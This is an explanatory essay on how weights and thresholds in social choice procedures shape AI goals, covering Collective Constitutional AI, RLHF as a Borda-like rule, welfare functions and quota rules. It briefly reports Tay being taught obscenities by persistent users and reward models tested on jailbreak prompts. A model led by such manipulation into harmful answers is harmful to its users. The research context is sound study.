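# How weights and thresholds shape the goals an AI derives from human values

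## Where weights and thresholds enter the making of an AI's goals

AI developers sometimes derive a system's goals from the values of many people instead of choosing the goals themselves. Because people disagree, the developers need a procedure that turns conflicting answers into one result. Any such procedure needs weights, which set how much each person or group counts, and thresholds, which set how much agreement is enough. Economists, philosophers and political scientists study these procedures in a field called social choice theory. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

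### A constitution from two groups of voters

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults in 2023 which rules a chatbot should follow. The participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people mark short statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass" and can add their own. The organisers removed duplicate, hateful, nonsensical and off-topic statements, leaving 275. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns.

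Huang and colleagues had to decide how much each group should count. They scored a statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that agreed. The formula does not include the groups' sizes. In an invented example, one group has 700 members and the other has 300. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, 84.5 per cent of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A statement with 86 per cent agreement in both groups has only slightly more support overall, but scores 0.74.

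They also had to decide how much approval was enough. Anthropic already had a constitution, a written list of principles, for its chatbot Claude. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the best-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. This set the cut-off score at 0.723, so the first invented statement above would have been left out and the second included. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold had no "true" reference point, but matching the constitution's length made the two lists comparable and lowered the risk that training would go wrong. They could instead have kept every statement and used the high-scoring ones more often during training, which would have replaced the threshold with a set of weights.

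Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* lists some of the statements that failed. One put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither became a principle because neither had enough support in both groups. The final list of principles shared roughly half its concepts with the one Anthropic's staff had written.

The case illustrates most of the terms the subject needs. A *profile* is the full list of everyone's preferences before they are combined. Here it consisted of the votes, and it had gaps because nobody came close to voting on everything. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's values or preferences into one result; here the rule was to multiply, rank and cut. A *weight* is a number that sets how much a person, a group, a rank position or a strength of preference counts in the rule. The two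 groups had equal weights, so if they differed in size, each member of the smaller group had more influence on the score. A *threshold* is the level of support, or of strength of claim, that something must reach before the rule acts on it. A *goal set* is the resulting set of principles, objectives or behaviour that developers give an AI.

An *acceptable goal set* is one that meets a stated standard of being good enough, a definition that means little unless we know whose standard it is. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible chatbot answers, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, deferred others, and set aside others for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company therefore made the final decision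 by its own standard, not the participants'. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, proposes a standard that belongs to neither side: the principles should be fair ones that people with widely varying moral beliefs can endorse on reflection.

Sometimes the inputs are amounts of benefit instead of votes. A *welfare function* is a formula that turns each person's level of benefit into one score for the whole group. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer that gives everyone a benefit of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The two answers tie if the welfare function adds the benefits, but the even answer wins if it multiplies them, by 4 to 3 in a group of two. Multiplying the approval rates of two opinion groups has a similar effect, since a low rate in either group lowers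 the product.

### Two routes from people's values to a model's behaviour

A list of principles affects an AI's goals only through training. In Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic used, a grader model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Developers use many of these choices to train the chatbot towards the kind of answer that the grader picks. The weights given to different training examples also affect the result. In the first attempts to train a model on the public constitution, examples about avoiding harm made up so much of the data that a trial model responded to "hey" with an apology for its earlier harmful answers. The team fixed this by reducing the weight on those examples, and Anthropic says the weighting mattered far more than it had expected.

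Written principles are now an established way of shaping commercial models. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would train Claude on an 84-page constitution (Sibarium, 2026, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*). OpenAI revises its Model Spec partly in response to public feedback, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. An article in Lawfare points out that such constitutions, unlike legal ones, do not come out of a democratic process. Written principles can also leave questions open. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, which would keep lasting disagreements on the record.

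The other route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it needs no written principles at all. People whom researchers call annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then build a reward model, a program that gives every answer a numerical score, and adjust it until the scores predict the choices. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

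P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent. In the last step, the developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

The size of that penalty can determine whether the chatbot still gives the answer that a minority of annotators prefer. Suppose 73 per cent of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, and the untrained chatbot gives each half the time. The scores of the two answers then differ by 1. By the formula Halpern and colleagues give for the ideal result of training, a penalty of 1 produces a chatbot that is blunt 73 per cent of the time, matching the annotators. With a penalty one fifth as large, the chatbot is blunt more than 99 per cent of the time. The penalty has this effect even though it is not a weight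 in the sense defined above, since it is not attached to any person or preference.

Gabriel argues that learning from people's choices still leaves open the question of what to align an AI with, because someone must pick the people and the data.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot avoid these decisions and sorts them into three stages. The stages apply to both routes.

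A person has *standing* if their values count. The most familiar threshold for standing is an age limit. Americans can vote from the age of 18, and a similar limit applied worldwide would give a weight of zero to a large part of humanity, since about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. The chatbot constitution left out children, everyone outside the United States, and anyone who had not recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. The organisers added that last filter because people in their trial runs who knew nothing of the subject sent in confused statements. OpenAI's survey included only people who could read English.

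*Measurement* means finding out what a person values, for example by survey, vote or observed behaviour. It can also mean working out what people would want after ideal reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and had thought longer. Different methods can give different results for the same person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would speed, but if it followed her answer about how people ought to drive, it would save energy.

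Turning people's ratings of AI answers into choices between pairs requires a threshold for how large a gap in scores counts as a preference. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) set this minimum at zero for a dataset in which people had scored several chatbot answers at a time. Any gap therefore counted, and a gap of one point counted as much as a gap of fifty. They note that a higher minimum would remove some noise. It would also remove mild preferences, and anyone who gave every answer nearly the same score would drop out of the data.

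*Aggregation* combines the measurements into one result. The simplest rule is a majority vote, with equal weights and a threshold of one half. Many developers apply it before they fit a reward model. If two out of three annotators prefer answer A, the developers record only that A was preferred and leave out the third annotator's opinion.

People do not get equal weights by default, however. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever sent it messages on Twitter, so each person's weight was in effect the number of messages they sent, and a small group of persistent users taught it obscenities. Sana and colleagues guard against this by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons they supplied. In one version of their method, they also weight each rater by their chance of being drawn in an imagined lottery. The lottery selects a panel of 145 people that has to match the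 US adult population on seven traits, including age, religion and education. Raters from groups that are underrepresented in the dataset are more likely to be drawn, so they count for more.

Some weights arise without anyone choosing them. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that debate policy on behalf of individual people. The agents moved policies towards what the people they represented wanted, but an agent had more influence when its instructions told it to be wordier or less cooperative. A person's influence therefore depended partly on how they had written their agent's instructions.

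### Errors about one truth and disagreements about values

Combining many judgments into one is easy to justify when everybody is trying to get the same fact right, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. Suppose that annotators check whether a chatbot has done a sum correctly, and that each is independently right 60 per cent of the time. The majority verdict of three annotators will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and that of 101 annotators about 98 per cent, because individual errors cancel.

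Suppose annotators are asked whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle with someone who has written a bad novel, and 60 per cent of the population would choose blunt. Asking thousands more people will measure that share more precisely but won't change it. The other 40 per cent haven't made a mistake for the majority to correct, so a majority vote settles the dispute in favour of the larger side. That may be fair, but it has to be justified by an argument about fairness rather than by the statistics of error.

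Standard RLHF does not separate the two situations. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the method treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared truth. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to combine judgments depends on the annotators' role. A yes-or-no majority is defensible when they supply evidence about a fact, but when they supply evidence about what a community thinks, developers should keep the percentages because they want to know how opinion is spread. Annotators may also have authority to represent the public, like a small legislature, and then the choice of rule needs moral argument. Or they may merely stand in for the designers. Coyne cites OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less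 than 75 per cent of the time. This threshold determines whose judgments count, and it makes sense only if the aim is to capture the designers' view.

Annotator error and disagreement can produce identical data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which three annotators judged whether each post was hateful or merely offensive. When they split two to one, the dissenting annotator may have had a different standard or may have misread the post, and three votes are too few to tell which. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may have no preference and choose an answer only because the task requires one. More annotators per item, and some knowledge of who they are, would help distinguish these cases.

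### Three questions and five views

When the disagreement is real, no fact about the profile determines which weights and thresholds are correct. This leaves three questions. How does the goal set depend on the weights and thresholds? Can developers avoid that dependence, or at least make it harmless? Must everyone end up with the same goal set, or may different groups have different ones that are each acceptable?

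An example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows why the last question arises. Two groups of equal weight answer a question, and 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the population's overall figure of 50 per cent, but it misrepresents both groups badly.

Five views compete over whether the dependence is avoidable and whether it matters:

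- Designers cannot escape making moral choices of their own when they set the numbers, whichever procedure they adopt.
- Principled rules can fix the numbers, so that designers need not pick them arbitrarily.
- An AI should act only on those goals that survive every reasonable choice of weights.
- Several different goal sets may all be good enough, in which case it matters little which of them the numbers pick out.
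- Different groups should have different goal sets, a possibility that OpenAI leaves open when it mentions future work on "multiple defaults, each reflecting different perspectives and value systems".

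## How changing the weights changes the chosen goals

The five views are all responses to the fact that changing the weights can change the goal set even when nobody's preferences change. A few invented examples, small enough to check by hand, show how this happens.

### Points for first, second and third place

Suppose that 24 people rank three possible goals for an AI.

| Ranking, best to worst | People |
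|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 |
| A, C, B | 7 |
| B, A, C | 3 |
| B, C, A | 5 |
| C, B, A | 6 |

A designer gives a goal 1 point for each first place, s points for each second place and nothing for a third place. The designer can set s, the weight on second place, anywhere from 0 to 1. Goal A has 10 first places and 3 second places, so it scores 10 + 3s. Goal B scores 8 + 9s, and goal C scores 6 + 12s.

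When s is 0, only first places count and A wins. When s is 1, a second place is worth as much as a first, and C wins with 18 points to B's 17 and A's 13. A and B tie at s = 1/3 with 11 points each, and B and C tie at s = 2/3 with 14 each. So A wins below 1/3, B wins between 1/3 and 2/3, and C wins above 2/3. A has the most first places but also the most last places, while C has the fewest of both. By choosing s, the designer decides how much strong support counts relative to broad acceptability.

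Majority votes between pairs of goals would not produce an overall winner, because B beats A by 14 votes to 10, C beats B by 13 to 11, and A beats C by 13 to 11. This is a *majority cycle*, and it can occur even when each person's ranking is consistent. Whichever goal the designer adopts, there is another that most people prefer.

Setting s to one half gives the *Borda rule*, which scores an option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the other options. If the points are doubled, a first place earns 2 because the person prefers that goal to both of the others, and a second place earns 1 because the person prefers it to one of them. B wins with 25 points, against 24 for C and 23 for A.

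As s rises from 0 to 1, the order of the goals changes from ABC to BAC, then to BCA, and finally to CBA. Four orders is the most that any profile with three options can produce. According to Saari's *Mathematics and Voting* (2008), a single profile with n options can yield up to (n − 1) × (n − 1)! different rankings without ties when only the points for each place change. (Here, (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1.) That makes 18 of the 24 possible rankings for four options, and more than three million for ten. With four or more options, some profiles allow every option to finish in every position, depending on the points.

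These are worst cases, but the effect can also be large when the profile is not unusual. In *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, Anderson, Camara and Pike (2019) work through an election with 38 voters and four candidates. One candidate has no first places but 31 second places. That candidate wins with the Borda points of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but comes last if only first places count. They then show how an official who has seen the ballots could pick the points to suit a favourite. If the four places earn 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 points, a candidate who comes second under both of those rules wins by 19 points to 18.6.

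Their method also shows that one option finishes ahead of another whatever the points are if it leads on first places, on first and second places together, on the top three places, and so on. This is because every scoring rule of this kind is a mixture of those tallies. In the 24-person example, no goal has such a lead. A is ahead on first places (10, against 8 for B and 6 for C), but C is ahead on first and second places together (18, against 17 for B and 13 for A).

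Saari reports a calculation, made with Maria Tataru, of how likely the choice of points is to affect the outcome when a very large number of voters rank three options. If the six possible rankings are equally common on average, so that the contest is close, the chance is 69 per cent. It would be lower if voters clearly favoured one option.

Saari traces the conflict between scoring rules to voters with exactly opposite rankings. Sixteen of the 24 people in the example form eight such pairs. Three pairs rank the goals ABC and CBA, and five rank them ACB and BCA. Each pair cancels out in a head-to-head vote between any two goals, but their points cancel only when s is one half. For example, a person who ranks the goals ACB and another who ranks them BCA together give 1 point to A, 1 to B and 2s to C. Another six people form two sets of three with the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC. They create the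 majority cycle but give every goal the same number of points whatever s is. The last two people rank the goals CBA and BAC, and together they put B ahead for any s above 0. The scoring rules therefore disagree over the winner only because of the opposed pairs. Saari takes this as a reason to prefer the Borda rule, since opposed voters ought to cancel out. A designer who thinks keen support deserves extra credit could reply that the pairs contain information about which goals people feel strongly about.

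### Weights on groups, and the units of benefit

Rankings don't show how much people gain or lose. Suppose instead a designer can measure benefits and must choose one of three policies for an AI that serves two groups.

| Policy | Benefit to group 1 | Benefit to group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 7 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 10 |

If group 1 has weight w and group 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted totals are 10w for X, 6 + w for Y and 10 − 10w for Z. Z has the highest total when w is below 4/11 (about 0.36), Y when w is between 4/11 and 2/3, and X when w is above 2/3.

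Equal weights of one half therefore lead to Y. Now suppose someone records group 2's benefits in a unit half the size, which doubles the numbers. Y now gives group 2 a benefit of 12 and Z gives it 20. With equal weights, X scores 5, Y scores 9.5 and Z scores 10, so the choice switches from Y to Z, although nobody's actual benefits or views have changed. The choice of unit acts as a hidden weight, because doubling group 2's numbers has the same effect as counting the group twice, or setting w at 1/3 in the old units.

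This would be a simple bookkeeping error if everyone's benefits were measured in a common unit, as mass is in kilograms. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) explain in *Policy Aggregation* why they are not. An AI can infer from a person's behaviour which policies the person prefers, but the person would behave the same way if all the numbers representing their benefits were doubled. The designer therefore cannot tell from behaviour which scale is right. Alamdari and colleagues also note that economists and philosophers have long doubted that a universal scale exists for comparing one person's benefits with another's.

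A designer could rescale each person's numbers so that their worst policy gets 0 and their best gets 1. The result then no longer depends on the arbitrary units of the original numbers, but someone who hardly cares which policy wins gets the same range as someone whose livelihood depends on it. Rescaling therefore amounts to deciding that both should have equal influence.

### Priority to the worse off

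Two designers who agree on the units and give both groups equal weight can still choose different policies if one is more concerned about whoever has least. Suppose policy P gives the two groups 12 and 1, Q gives them 7 and 4, and R gives them 5 and 5.

| Policy | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (12, 1) | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| Q (7, 4) | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| R (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | **5** |

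P has the largest sum, Q the largest product and R the largest minimum. These welfare functions are special cases of one formula, the power mean, which Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use to study AI policies that affect several people. For benefits x₁ to xₙ, all above zero, the score is

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. It approaches the nth root of the product of the benefits as p approaches 0, and the smallest benefit as p falls towards minus infinity. The designer can also choose any value in between. In the example, policy P ranks first when p is above about 0.64, Q when p is between about −1.5 and 0.64, and R when p is below about −1.5.

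The number p sets how much weight people get depending on how well off they are. A small extra benefit to someone who already has x raises the score in proportion to x^(p − 1). Under policy P, one group has a benefit of 12 and the other has 1. At p = 1, a little extra counts the same for both groups. At p = 0 it counts 12 times as much for the poorer group, and at p = −1 it counts 144 times as much.

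Kim and colleagues point out that the power means are the only welfare functions that satisfy a list of standard requirements. Among other things, the score must go up when people benefit more, it must not depend on which person gets which benefit, and the ranking of policies must stay the same if everyone's benefits are multiplied by the same factor. But these requirements do not determine p, and Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p sometimes leads to a very different policy.

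A small set of policies can still come close to the best available score at every value of p. In the example, Q alone is never more than 20 per cent below it. Kim and colleagues simulated relief after a natural disaster, with limited aid to divide among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods. A set of two policies came within about 10 per cent of the best score at every value of p, and a set of four came within 0.2 per cent.

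If group 2's numbers double, every product doubles, to 24, 56 and 50, and Q still wins. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a practical advantage of the product, because developers need not tune the relative scales of different people's rewards. The minimum does depend on those scales, so they can act as hidden weights, much as in the previous example. With group 2's numbers doubled, the smaller benefits are 2 under P, 7 under Q and 5 under R, so the minimum now favours Q instead of R.

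The product is sensitive to the point from which benefits count as zero. Suppose the designer measures group 2's benefits from a lower baseline, which adds 10 to each of them. The products are then 132 for P, 98 for Q and 75 for R, so P wins. With this welfare function, the outcome can therefore depend on whether the designer counts an AI's benefits from nothing at all or from the service that people already have.

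A designer can also combine fixed weights with priority to the worse off. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Who Should We Listen to More?* to decide whose preferences to check with real human answers when a budget covers only some of them and AI models have to guess the rest. Their formula gives each person a fixed weight and also has a parameter like p. They prove that if the parameter is low enough, the best choice is the one that does most for the worst-served person, whatever the fixed weights, provided that no other choice ties with it. The parameter may have to be very low, however. In the example of P, Q and R, if group 1 has nine times the weight of group 2, R wins only when p is below about −10, instead of −1.5.

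Developers have begun to apply these welfare functions to chatbots. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) sets out versions of RLHF that maximise the average, the product or the minimum of several parties' benefits. It weights the parties equally and calls this "a modeling and normative choice".

### Why the choice holds steady and then jumps

In the example of X, Y and Z, raising the weight on group 1 from 0.4 to 0.6 does not change the chosen goals, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 replaces Y with X. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI systems behave this way quite generally if people's preferences have a simple form.

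They consider an AI that has to choose between two responses whenever it receives a query. A list of features describes each response, for instance how candid and how kind it is. The main assumption is that each person's benefit from a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that differ from person to person. Wojtowicz and colleagues then define the *impact* of a model as the average amount of each feature that it delivers, compared with choosing responses at random:

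impact = average over queries of (feature difference between the two responses) × (probability of choosing the first − 1/2)

A person's gain from the model is the sum of each feature's impact multiplied by the weight that person puts on the feature. Since the model affects people's gains only through these impacts, a designer can ignore its parameters and consider only the set of impacts that some model could have.

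The set of the model's possible impacts is a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat faces and corners. With two features, it is a polygon. On each type of query, the model can choose the first response with any probability from 0 to 1, so its possible impacts there form a straight line segment. Adding these segments together gives the polytope. A weighted total of people's benefits is always highest at a corner, or along a whole edge or face if there is a tie.

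In an invented example with two features, candour and kindness, a chatbot receives three equally common types of query and can answer each one bluntly or gently. Group 1 cares only about candour and has weight w, while group 2 cares only about kindness and has weight 1 − w.

| Type of query | Candour gained by being blunt | Kindness lost | Blunt is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | w is above 1/5 |
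| 2 | 2 | 2 | w is above 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | w is above 4/5 |

There are eight ways to be blunt or gentle on three types of query, but only four are best for some w: gentle on everything, blunt on type 1 only, blunt on types 1 and 2, and blunt on everything. Moving the weight from 0.25 to 0.45 changes nothing, but moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 flips every answer to type 2 queries. A real chatbot gets far more than three types of query, so its polytope has many more corners and each jump affects fewer answers. Its overall behaviour may then seem to change smoothly with the weights, although the answer to any one query still flips at a single point.

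The flip is sharper when the chatbot chooses more decisively. At w = 0.6, being blunt on a query of type 2 brings a weighted gain of 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. If this gain is the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, the chatbot is blunt 60 per cent of the time. If training makes all the gaps ten times as large, it is blunt 98 per cent of the time. At w = 0.4 the corresponding figures are 40 and 2 per cent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model reaches a corner exactly only in the limit as its parameters grow without bound, but that the shortfall shrinks exponentially.

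Weights cannot select every compromise. Suppose that policy Y is unavailable and the only compromise is to follow X and Z half the time each, which gives each group 5 on average. At any w other than one half, either X or Z has a higher weighted total than this mixture, and at one half all three tie. A designer who wants the even split has to use a different welfare function, such as the product, or guarantee group 2 a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a guarantee is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people it protects. If group 1 has a weight of 0.6 and group 2 must get at least 5, the guarantee acts like adding 0.2 to group 2's weight of 0.4, which makes X, Z and the mixture tie.

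These results hold only approximately if the list of features leaves out something people care about or if training changes the features themselves. The designer also has to know roughly which queries the AI will receive, because those queries determine the polytope's shape.

### Weights that developers set without noticing

Developers who use standard RLHF don't choose an s, a w or a p, but the method still sets numbers like these. For example, a person's weight depends on how many labels they supply. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same average effect on people as a lottery. For each query, the lottery picks one of the annotators who judged that kind of query, with probability proportional to how many labels each supplied, and gives the answer that annotator would choose. If one group supplies 70 per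 cent of the labels on medical questions, it has 70 per cent of the weight on those questions, whatever its share of the population.

RLHF also weights rank positions as the Borda rule does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for cases where annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often. In the version by Halpern and colleagues, which covers other cases as well, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to unlimited data ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda rule, provided that each answer's score can take any value.

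Fitting the model means adjusting the answers' rewards until no small change would improve the predictions. At that point, each answer's average predicted chance of beating the answers in the comparison pool equals how often people actually prefer it to them, which is its Borda score. The predicted chance always rises with the answer's reward, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

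If A, B and C in the 24-person example are answers to a prompt, annotators prefer B to a randomly chosen rival 52.1 per cent of the time. The figure is 50 per cent for C and 47.9 per cent for A. The fitted scores are about 0.056 for B, 0 for C and −0.056 for A. The developer has in effect set s to one half, probably without knowing there was a choice.

An AI that combines people's comparisons by the Borda rule ignores how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Suppose each of these users loses 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot includes the information, while the 20 per cent of users with low incomes gain 20 units each. Including it brings an average gain of 3.2 units, but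 four in five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda rule generally replaces each person's benefit from an option with the option's percentile in that person's own ordering, so a first choice gets the same score however much the person needs it. They add that this may sometimes be good, since it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

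The mix of instructions given to annotators can also act as a weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 per cent of the jailbreaks, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25 per cent for the model trained on both.

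If developers record only the majority verdict on each comparison, their reward model no longer follows the Borda rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, it instead ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. In the 24-person example, each answer beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three scores are equal and training does not favour any of them.

Another hidden number is how often each answer appears in the comparisons. An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers are in the pool, and Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose that 60 per cent of the answers in the pool are versions of C, 20 per cent are A and 20 per cent are B, and that a comparison between two versions of the same answer counts as a tie. People now prefer A to a randomly drawn answer 50.8 per cent of the time,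 compared with 50 per cent for C and 49.2 per cent for B, so A comes top instead of B. If versions of B fill 60 per cent of the pool, C comes top, and if versions of A do, B comes top. Because of the majority cycle, the extra copies help whichever answer beats the copied one head to head. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed correcting for this by giving less weight to answers with many near-duplicates.

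The theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, but real reward models compute all scores from the same parameters, so raising one answer's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simple class of such models, the fitted scores can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. This happens when other comparisons have a larger effect on the fit. The frequency of each kind of comparison in the data therefore acts as another weight.

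The fitted scores in the 24-person example differ only slightly, but a low penalty for drifting from the starting model magnifies the differences. In the formula Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the frequency of each answer by e^(score ÷ penalty) and then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the chatbot starts by giving A, B and C equally often, and the comparison pool is balanced, so that B has the highest score. With a penalty of 1, the trained chatbot gives B 35 per cent of the time, hardly more than the third it started with. With a penalty of 0.01, it gives B more than 99 per cent of the time. If versions of C fill 60 per cent of the pool instead, the chatbot trained with a penalty of 0.01 gives A about 96 per cent of the time, although all 24 people rank the answers as before.

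## How changing the thresholds changes the chosen goals

After a rule scores the possible goals, a threshold determines which ones the AI receives. Two designers who use the same weights can still end up with different goals if one requires more agreement, or requires it from different people.

### Five principles and two groups

Suppose that 70 per cent of a population belong to group 1 and 30 per cent to group 2, and a chatbot's designers ask both groups about five principles. The table shows the percentage who approve of each principle.

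| Principle | Group 1 | Group 2 | Whole population | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 90 | 85 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| P2 | 80 | 55 | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| P3 | 60 | 75 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
| P4 | 95 | 35 | 77 | 65 |
| P5 | 45 | 90 | 58.5 | 67.5 |

The designers could use a pooled threshold, which applies to the whole population's approval, or a *group threshold*, which each group has to meet separately. They could also apply a threshold to the average of the two groups' approval, which gives the groups equal weight.

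| Threshold | Principles adopted |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent of the whole population | P1, P2, P3, P4 |
| 75 per cent of the whole population | P1, P4 |
| 50 per cent of each group | P1, P2, P3 |
| 60 per cent of each group | P1, P3 |
| 60 per cent on the average of the groups | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 |

A strict pooled threshold keeps P4 and drops P3, while a strict group threshold does the opposite. Raising the pooled threshold removes the principles in the order P5, P3, P2, P4, P1. Raising the group threshold removes them in the order P4, P5, P2, P3, P1. The two kinds of threshold therefore never produce the same list of two, three or four principles.

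With a pooled threshold, high approval in a large group can make up for low approval in a small one, which is how P4 passes although 65 per cent of group 2 do not approve of it. A group threshold gives every group a veto, whatever its size. The result then depends on how the designers divide people into groups, and it can change even if nobody's views do. Suppose 95 per cent of one half of group 2 and 55 per cent of the other half approve of P3. If the designers treat the halves as separate groups, P3 no longer has 60 per cent approval in every group.

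Small errors matter most for principles close to a threshold. P5 would reach the pooled threshold of 60 per cent if group 1 made up two-thirds of the population instead of 70 per cent, so a slight imbalance in who answers a survey could add P5 to the list. P3 has exactly 60 per cent approval in group 1. If the designers estimated that figure from a random sample of 700 members, they would get a result below 60 per cent about half the time.

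*Collective Constitutional AI* multiplied the groups' approval rates, and its cut-off of 0.723 would leave only P1. Designers could also fix the number of principles in advance. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values. With a fixed number, the selection still depends on how designers rank the principles. A list of two includes P4 if they rank each principle by its approval in the whole population, and P3 if they rank it by its approval in whichever group favours it less.

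### Principles that pass separately but not together

These examples treat each principle as a separate question, but principles can conflict. Suppose three people consider whether a chatbot should answer questions about drug doses (p), whether it should be open to children (q), and whether both should be true (p and q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
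| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent, because a chatbot cannot answer questions about doses and be open to children without doing both. Grossi, a computer scientist, uses the same pattern of votes to teach this problem.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, worked out which thresholds rule out such contradictions. They study quota rules, which accept a proposition if at least a set number of people accept it. The number can differ from one proposition to another. Their condition concerns minimal inconsistent sets, which are sets of propositions that cannot all be true together but could be if any one of them were dropped. Here p, q and "not both" form such a set. If n people vote and a minimal inconsistent set contains z propositions, the thresholds for those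 propositions must satisfy

sum of the thresholds > n × (z − 1)

A quota rule is guaranteed to avoid contradictions only if this condition holds for every minimal inconsistent set. If all propositions have the same threshold m, the condition becomes m > n − n/z, where z is the number of propositions in the largest such set.

With 300 people and three conflicting propositions, requiring more than 200 votes for each proposition, or more than two-thirds of the people, prevents a contradiction. If p, q and "not both" each had at least 201 votes, they would have at least 603 in total. But a consistent person can accept at most two of the three, so 300 people can cast at most 600. A threshold of exactly 200 still allows the contradiction. If 100 people vote like each of the three people in the table, all three propositions get 200 votes and pass.

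The condition restricts the sum of the thresholds, so they need not be equal. With 100 people, p and q could each pass with 51 votes, provided that "not both" needed 99. This rule would strongly favour allowing both. If all the thresholds are equal, they have to rise as conflicts involve more propositions. When ten propositions conflict but any nine of them are compatible, each needs more than 90 per cent of the vote.

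A high threshold avoids contradictions by leaving questions open. If 300 people are divided equally among the three patterns of answers and the threshold is 201 votes, neither p nor q is accepted. Neither is rejected, since each rejection has only 100 votes. The combination is also neither accepted nor rejected, so the chatbot's designers learn nothing about what it should do.

Under this rule, a group can also accept propositions without accepting what follows from them. Suppose that 200 people accept both p and q, 50 accept only p, and 50 accept only q. Then p and q pass with 250 votes each, but their combination gets 200, one vote short of the threshold. An AI that inferred the combination from p and q would act on a proposition that had not met the threshold. Dietrich and List show that if three or more propositions can conflict in this way, a uniform threshold must require unanimity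 to guarantee that the group accepts everything that follows from its decisions.

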